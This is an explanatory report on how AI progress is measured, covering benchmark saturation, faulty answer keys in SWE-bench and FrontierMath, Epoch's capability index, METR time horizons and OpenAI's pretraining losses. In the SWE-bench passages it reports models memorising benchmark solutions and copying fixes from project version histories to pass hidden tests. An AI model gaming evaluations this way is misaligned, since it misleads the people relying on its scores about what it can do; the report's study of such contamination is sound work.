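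Benchmarks for programming agents use automated tests as their answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source projects, and a model solves a task if its code change passes tests that it can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that were not part of the task.

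The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them, and it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If none of those 82 could be passed fairly and the rest of the benchmark were sound, the ceiling would be about 84 percent, and a record of 80.9 percent would be close to it. At that point, we would expect scores to flatten even if models were still improving quickly.

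A model can score above the ceiling if it has memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from three companies, and each could reproduce details of the original fix for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

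OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Models can still score 80 percent partly because some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. Human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of all tasks broken, including 9.4 percent of all tasks where the main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete solutions. The remaining 25 percent or so have faults that should make a correct solution fail, so a fair score should stop at around 75 percent. Models may have guessed some of the unstated requirements, but copying also contributed to the higher scores. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied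 solutions from the projects' version histories.

FrontierMath shows that a faulty answer key can distort scores long before they approach 100 percent. Epoch AI commissioned its several hundred original problems from expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher hours. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of the problems and used 10 percent as a cautious estimate of the true rate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42 percent. All scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

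Shortly before the correction, the best model scored 50 percent, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. If a third of the problems did have fatal errors, that model had solved roughly three quarters of the sound ones. An observer who took 100 percent as the ceiling would have thought that scores could still rise by 50 points.

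### Telling the causes apart

The questions that strong models still fail give the best clues.

| Cause | Questions that models still fail | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rare skills | Narrow topics or tricks that seldom come up in training, whether or not people find them hard | More training data of that kind |
| Hard questions | The ones that weaker models and human experts also find hardest | Greater general ability |
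| Wrong answer keys | Ones where strong models agree with each other and contradict the key | Correcting the key |

A missing skill often shows up as a consistent mistake. When Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events happened second, several named the first more than 85 percent of the time. People find such questions easy, so difficulty can't explain the mistake, and the models still failed after the faulty questions were removed. The Apple experiments from the previous section tested the effect of training data directly. Models trained only on general web text stayed at chance level on programming, no matter how much compute they were given.

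For hard questions, researchers can check why scores flatten by converting them into log-odds, after allowing for guessing. If the log-odds keep rising at their earlier pace while the percentage flattens, the slowdown comes from how the test converts ability into a percentage. If the log-odds flatten too, either ability is growing more slowly or the score is nearing a ceiling below 100 percent, and only an audit of the answers can show which.

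Audits have become easier as models have improved. When a strong model repeatedly gives the same "wrong" answer, that is a good reason to check the answer key. Both OpenAI and Epoch AI used AI systems to find suspect tasks. Many faults in older benchmarks may have gone unnoticed because no model was good enough for its disagreement with the key to be strong evidence of an error.

### How common saturation is

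*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of saturation that was presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from the reports that large developers publish with their models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but still low, it calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model might make the scores differ again.

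To measure this, they compare the gap between the best model's score, s1, and the fifth-best model's score, s5, with the noise one would expect in that gap:

S = exp(−((s1 − s5) / SE)²), where SE = √((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n)

and n is the number of questions. An index of 1 means that the top five are level, and an index near 0 means that they are clearly apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The gap is 1 point and the expected noise 3.4 points, so the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

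The figure of 29 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on an unusual estimate of sampling noise. The usual formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, that choice makes the estimate about seven times larger. The top five models on that test were 11.4 points apart, which is only 1.2 times the study's estimate of noise but almost nine times the usual one. When Akhtar and colleagues tried other settings for test size, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same but fewer than a quarter of them remained in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

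The index also has no term for the second half of the definition, how close the scores are to a ceiling. LiveBench, which gets regular updates to keep its questions out of training data, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe that as stagnation.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated: more questions mean less expected noise, which lowers the index for the same gap. Hiding the test questions made no measurable difference, but only eight of the benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate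 benefit. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as much as those with free-form answers. English-only tests looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### Which tests still separate models

By late 2026, most of the benchmarks that made headlines between 2023 and 2025 gave little information about the leading models. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many other tests in science, mathematics and programming. According to Epoch AI, even the research group METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, has saturated.

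| Benchmark | Latest score in the sources above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.2 to 99.2% for the top five | Saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | 87% (Grok 4, July 2025) | Saturated by May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% (February 2026) | Faulty tasks and memorised solutions; OpenAI no longer reports it |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% (2026) | About 30% of tasks broken; OpenAI no longer recommends it |
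| FrontierMath, original version | 50% (spring 2026) | Replaced by a corrected version in June 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Top five 11.4 points apart | Still separated models in the ICML study, though some of its answers are disputed |

The older tests all use text-only tasks that software can grade easily and a human expert can solve within several hours each. Epoch AI argues that this combination no longer works for frontier models and that new tests must drop at least one of these features. They could use images or other media, much longer tasks, answers that are harder to grade, or tasks that no human expert can do.

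Mathematics has gone furthest in testing models on unsolved problems. Epoch AI began benchmarking models on open research problems in January 2026 and released FrontierMath Erdős that September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as 68 significant problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written for the proof checker Lean, so the test doesn't depend on an answer key that could contain errors, and because the problems were open, models had no published solutions to memorise. However, each of the 68 problems is worth about 1.5 points, so models that differ slightly in ability may well get the same score.

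Indexes that combine tests from a single field also separate models that look similar overall. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch AI's general index. It set a record on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the software engineering version.

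## Whether progress per release has slowed

Comparing models released years apart requires a scale that keeps working after individual tests saturate. On Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores about seven points above GPT-3.5, while many of the leading models of 2026 beat their predecessors by only one to three points. But developers now release models far more often, so smaller steps can still add up to faster progress over a year.

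### How the index combines different tests

The ECI uses the S-curve of Ho and colleagues, which predicts a score from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces capability to rise over time.

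Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. If both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0, then Model A, which takes only the easy test and scores 50 percent, has a capability of 0. Model B scores 90 percent on the easy test, so its capability is 2.2. It scores 20 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3.6. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50 percent, so its capability is also 3.6. In practice the slopes are unknown too and the formula never fits exactly, so the method needs plenty of overlap in which tests the models took. Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

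The fit does not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, which have to be chosen, as they were for Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the capability difference between those two models.

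Ho and colleagues found that capability closely tracks the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. By their formula, each ECI point lengthens the time horizon by roughly 17 percent, and 14 points make it nearly nine times as long.

### The trend since 2023

In Epoch AI's data through August 2026, the index rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models that set a record on release and by 14 points a year among reasoning models that did so. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning trend starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024.

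An earlier Epoch AI analysis grouped all types of model together and fitted a line with one bend to the index scores of the 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90 percent acceleration. The 90 percent confidence interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one, and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

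April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning can't explain the whole acceleration. Part of the rest may be that scores stalled after GPT-4's unusually large jump and then began rising again. By Epoch AI's scoring, GPT-4 reached 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus reached 126.5 almost a year later, and GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. The best non-reasoning score rose by an average of 6 points a year over this period, but it barely moved in the first year and rose by 11 points in the second, nearly as fast as in the reasoning era.

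A bend in a short, noisy series is also easy to find by accident. When Ho and colleagues ran their own search for a bend on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time. On real data, the same search found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also in April 2024. Other measures strengthen the case for an acceleration. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description of all three was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. All three rely on mathematics or programming, so they overlap and are not independent confirmations.

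If the trend since September 2024 had continued, the best model of mid-November 2026 would have scored 168, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the prediction interval. This result is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but it doesn't prove a new acceleration.

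### Smaller steps, more often

At 14 points a year, two models released six weeks apart differ by 1.6 points on average. The 90 percent interval around the score of Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. A typical six-week gain is much smaller than this uncertainty, so a reviewer can learn very little about the pace of progress by comparing two neighbouring releases.

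*Plotting AI model release cadence* puts the release rate in the second quarter of 2026 at six models a year for Anthropic, five for OpenAI and four for Google. Over the period studied, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled.

OpenAI's own history shows how much difference this makes. The table counts each release that raised OpenAI's best score in Epoch AI's data.

| Period | New OpenAI highs | Average wait | Average gain | Points per year |
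|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 170 days | 1.0 | 2 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 | 82 days | 3.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 5 | 52 days | 2.3 | 17 |

Between the last two periods, the average gain per release fell by almost a third, while the gain per year rose slightly. The table leaves out the 7.6-point jump from GPT-4o to o1-mini, which took five weeks.

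The small rise in pace from 15 to 17 points a year is not robust, because several of the later highs belong to "Pro" versions, which use more compute per answer. Among standard versions, OpenAI went from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, or about 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169, 19 points above GPT-5 in less than fourteen months, or more than 16 points a year. OpenAI's pace since GPT-5 has been a little below or above its earlier pace, depending on the releases compared, and gains per release shrank mainly because releases became more frequent.

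Version names add to the impression of a slowdown. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4 and came out 29 months later. OpenAI's models gained almost half as many points in the eight and a half months after GPT-5, but the gain was spread over five releases, none of them called GPT-6.

### Longer tasks

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays experts to attempt well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each AI model tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, and models usually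 finish much faster.

The first four rows of the table come from METR results that Epoch AI collected. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
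| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The time horizon doubled about every nine months from GPT-4 to o1-preview, and about every four months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half that, and she called her forecasts much too conservative.

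She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR's task set has few very long tasks, and the human time for many of those is a guess because nobody completed them under test conditions. When a model passes nearly every task, it is also hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The top of the interval is more than five times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with less than twice for GPT-4. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the time horizon kept doubling every four months after February, it would have reached roughly 60 hours by November, far beyond what those tasks could measure.

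METR therefore built a new set. Its capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

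The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the time horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better experts, a possibility that has not been tested. METR (2026) estimated that noise in the human times might inflate the top models' time horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30 percent, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 percent.

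However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models spent most of 2023 and 2024 in the easier range and crossed the harder one in about a year, so Fithian's correction makes recent progress look faster relative to earlier progress.

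### Whether there was a second acceleration

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic in particular had sped up again. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

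AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower, since it concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

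The shape of the acceleration is also open to dispute. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger class of model than its Opus line, during this period, and a single jump to a bigger model can look like a steeper trend if few data points follow it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos's results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat.

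Another objection to finding two accelerations, one in 2024 and one in 2025–26, is that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up once, at different times. OpenAI's pace changed in September 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. If Anthropic made a comparable change a year later, its own scores would rise much faster while it caught up, but the best score from any company would keep rising as before. Consistent with this, METR's estimate of the acceleration dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR also offers other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

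Epoch AI's public scores, together with the 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, allow a direct check.

| Whose best score | Period | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 20.4 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.6 | 22 |
| Any developer | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 15 |
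| Any developer | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 15 |
| Any developer | Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 11.5 | 28 |

The objection holds up to June 2026. Anthropic's pace rose by about 70 percent, but it started three points behind GPT-5, and the overall record kept rising at 15 points a year. Over the next five months, the record rose almost twice as fast. Anthropic already led at the start of that period, so catching up can't explain the faster rise. But five months is a short period, and an error of three points at each end could remove most of the apparent speed-up or make it much larger.

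### How far to trust the scale

All of these rates assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the index. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has shown that going from 160 to 170 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 140. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn steady progress into an acceleration, and compressing it would produce a slowdown, without changing the ranking of the models. The straight line since 2024 is partly a product of the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity.

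Comparing how long two companies took to cover the same range of scores avoids this problem. OpenAI took about 16 months to go from o1, at 142.7, to GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Anthropic covered nearly the same range, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5, in under 13 months. Stretching the scale would not change those times, so Anthropic was faster over that range, though following a leader may have been easier. The same method can't show whether the frontier as a whole has sped up, because the frontier passes through each range only once.

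The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even with no change in the models. Their collection probably over-represents mathematics and reasoning, where software can check the answer. Developers can train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so the index may rise faster than ability at work that is harder to score.

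Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He extrapolates from the ECI to a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real internal work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implies.

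The factor of 133 is very rough, because the 26.7 hours was converted from another index and is well outside the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. A large gap between time horizons is therefore compatible with fast progress on both kinds of task. The slower growth inside OpenAI casts more doubt on the benchmark trend, but the data cover only four months at one company.

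The index also gets less precise towards the top. The 90 percent interval around OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is about 3 points wide, and the one around Claude Fable 5 is more than 6. Fewer tests can distinguish between the best models, so each of those tests has more influence on the result. At 14 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress, and a slowdown or acceleration shorter than that would be hard to tell from noise.

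## What larger pretraining runs have bought

Epoch AI's index measures models after all their training, so it can't show how much of an improvement came from pretraining. Loss can show this because developers measure it on the base model, the model at the end of pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The losses hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply.

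### A loss calculated by hand

To calculate a loss, researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. In the next table, two models predict the last four words of "She poured milk into her coffee", with each word counted as one token.

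| Right next word | Model A's probability | −ln | Model B's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.39 |
| into | 60% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.51 |
| her | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| coffee | 45% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.90 | | 0.78 |

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of 0. Because of the logarithm, doubling a probability always lowers the loss by the same amount, whether it goes from 1 to 2 percent or from 50 to 100. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 2.5 for Model A and 2.2 for Model B. On average, Model A's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely words.

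Loss also measures how much a model could compress a text. In an ideal code, a token with probability p takes −log2(p) bits, so the four words take 5.2 bits with Model A and 4.5 with Model B, or 14 percent less. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

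Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's internal code that the company had kept out of the models' training data. According to the machine learning company Weights & Biases, OpenAI had already judged GPT-4.5 on private code because questions from public benchmarks often turn up in training data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a line with one bend to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by roughly 0.07 in the three years or so before the bend and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. The second drop is as large as the difference between Models A and B. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model, whose loss is lower still according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity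 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The earlier decline in loss was also uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-4.5 was the exception. Its loss in February 2025 was about 0.876, 3 percent lower than GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's response to Pachocki. OpenAI's later models lost this gain until GPT-5.5 recovered it in the spring of 2026.

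GPT-4.5 therefore affects how sudden the break looks. From GPT-5.2 onward, loss is flat and then falls steeply. The lowest loss to date instead falls once in early 2025, doesn't improve for more than a year, and falls steeply only after GPT-5.5, because the first months of the steep decline only brought loss back to GPT-4.5's level.

The ratio of seven is also less certain than the finding that loss fell faster, because the earlier slope is close to zero. If that slope had been 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about five.

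Pretraining methods can improve even when loss stays flat, because a developer can use a more efficient method either to reach a lower loss or to reach the same loss with a smaller model that costs less to run. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three each year. At that rate, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss in December 2025 with about a twentieth of the compute. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla law recommends for their size, to save compute when the models run. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its progress went toward making models cheaper to run.

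### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute roughly a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model until GPT-5, which probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to get similar gains, though larger pretraining runs still worked. Many people took the drop as a sign that larger runs no longer worked, at a time when the press was reporting a plateau.

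Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. In Epoch AI's example, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Tripling the pretraining would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling the later training would cost an extra $4 million. Once researchers learned to train reasoning models, tripling the later training was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute by a factor of about ten without losing performance, so the model in the example could be matched for $22 million instead of $202 million.

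These are round numbers for illustration. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But each experiment on a larger model takes more time and compute, and OpenAI did not have enough high-quality training problems. It was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming.

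OpenAI was also short of chips. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the hundredfold pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at the start of 2025, and that such a run would probably have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

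Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the advantage of later training to disappear soon. It cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would become $200 million in eight months, and tripling it again would cost as much as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

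OpenAI has not published a figure to confirm this, but it did carry out a much larger training run. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), Brockman described GPT-6 Astra as the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to a Chinese report on the interview by 卜, *OpenAI总裁*. Transformer cites a leak that GPT-4's run used about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate by You puts the later H100 chip at about three times as good. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 H100s for the same length of time, the run took about 12 times the compute of GPT-4. Newer chips or a longer run would raise that number.

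### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

The scaling laws described earlier give a rough estimate of how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.78. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured and no irreducible loss, it would take about 17 times the compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.5 and the rest falls with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154, it would take about 10 times. Neither exponent was measured on OpenAI's code, so the true multiple could be well outside this range.

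Larger runs could account for much of a gain that size, but the timing doesn't fit well. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, months after the bend in February. Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3, whose Codex version came out on 5 February, according to Epoch AI. Some other change must have started the fall, unless OpenAI had already enlarged its runs before Astra.

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes as the null hypothesis that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed. On this account, its researchers kept finding improvements, which the company could apply all at once when it had solved its pretraining problems. It had also accumulated far more computing power than its models were using, so it could follow up with several larger runs in quick succession. In support, gw cites Brockman's description of Spud, the codename for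 a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that about five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2. Large training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for a bigger one.

Two years of ordinary research might well be enough for a jump like this. If efficiency triples each year, it improves ninefold in two years. Patel and Han's experiments imply a slower pace. They trained small models with the publicly known methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 3.5 in two. Patel and Han warn that data quality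 may matter less for large models, and that better model designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible.

A backlog worth a factor of 3.5 to 9, combined with several times more compute, would account for the 10- to 17-fold gain. The break therefore doesn't require an unusual speed-up in research. But gw's account relies on Brockman's remark and on what industry observers believe about failed runs, and gw does not claim that it is certain.

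If AI agents now help researchers find better training methods, efficiency could improve faster than it used to. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up makes this plausible, but AI help is a more believable explanation for the later part of OpenAI's fall than for the start. A model that OpenAI released in February 2026 finished pretraining earlier, so the work behind it dates largely from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

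Progress has also sped up suddenly before without help from coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that nobody credited them with the acceleration of 2024, because they weren't good enough yet. People usually attribute that acceleration to reinforcement learning, which can't explain OpenAI's falling loss because the company measures the loss before that stage begins. But the 2024 acceleration shows that a company's progress can double in speed when one new method starts to work.

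### Whether the fall is a measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for the change.

Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 100. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.00. If a new tokenizer makes longer tokens and needs only 95, the average rises to 1.05, although the model predicts the file just as well. Such a change would have made GPT-4o and every later model look about 5 percent worse compared with GPT-4, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

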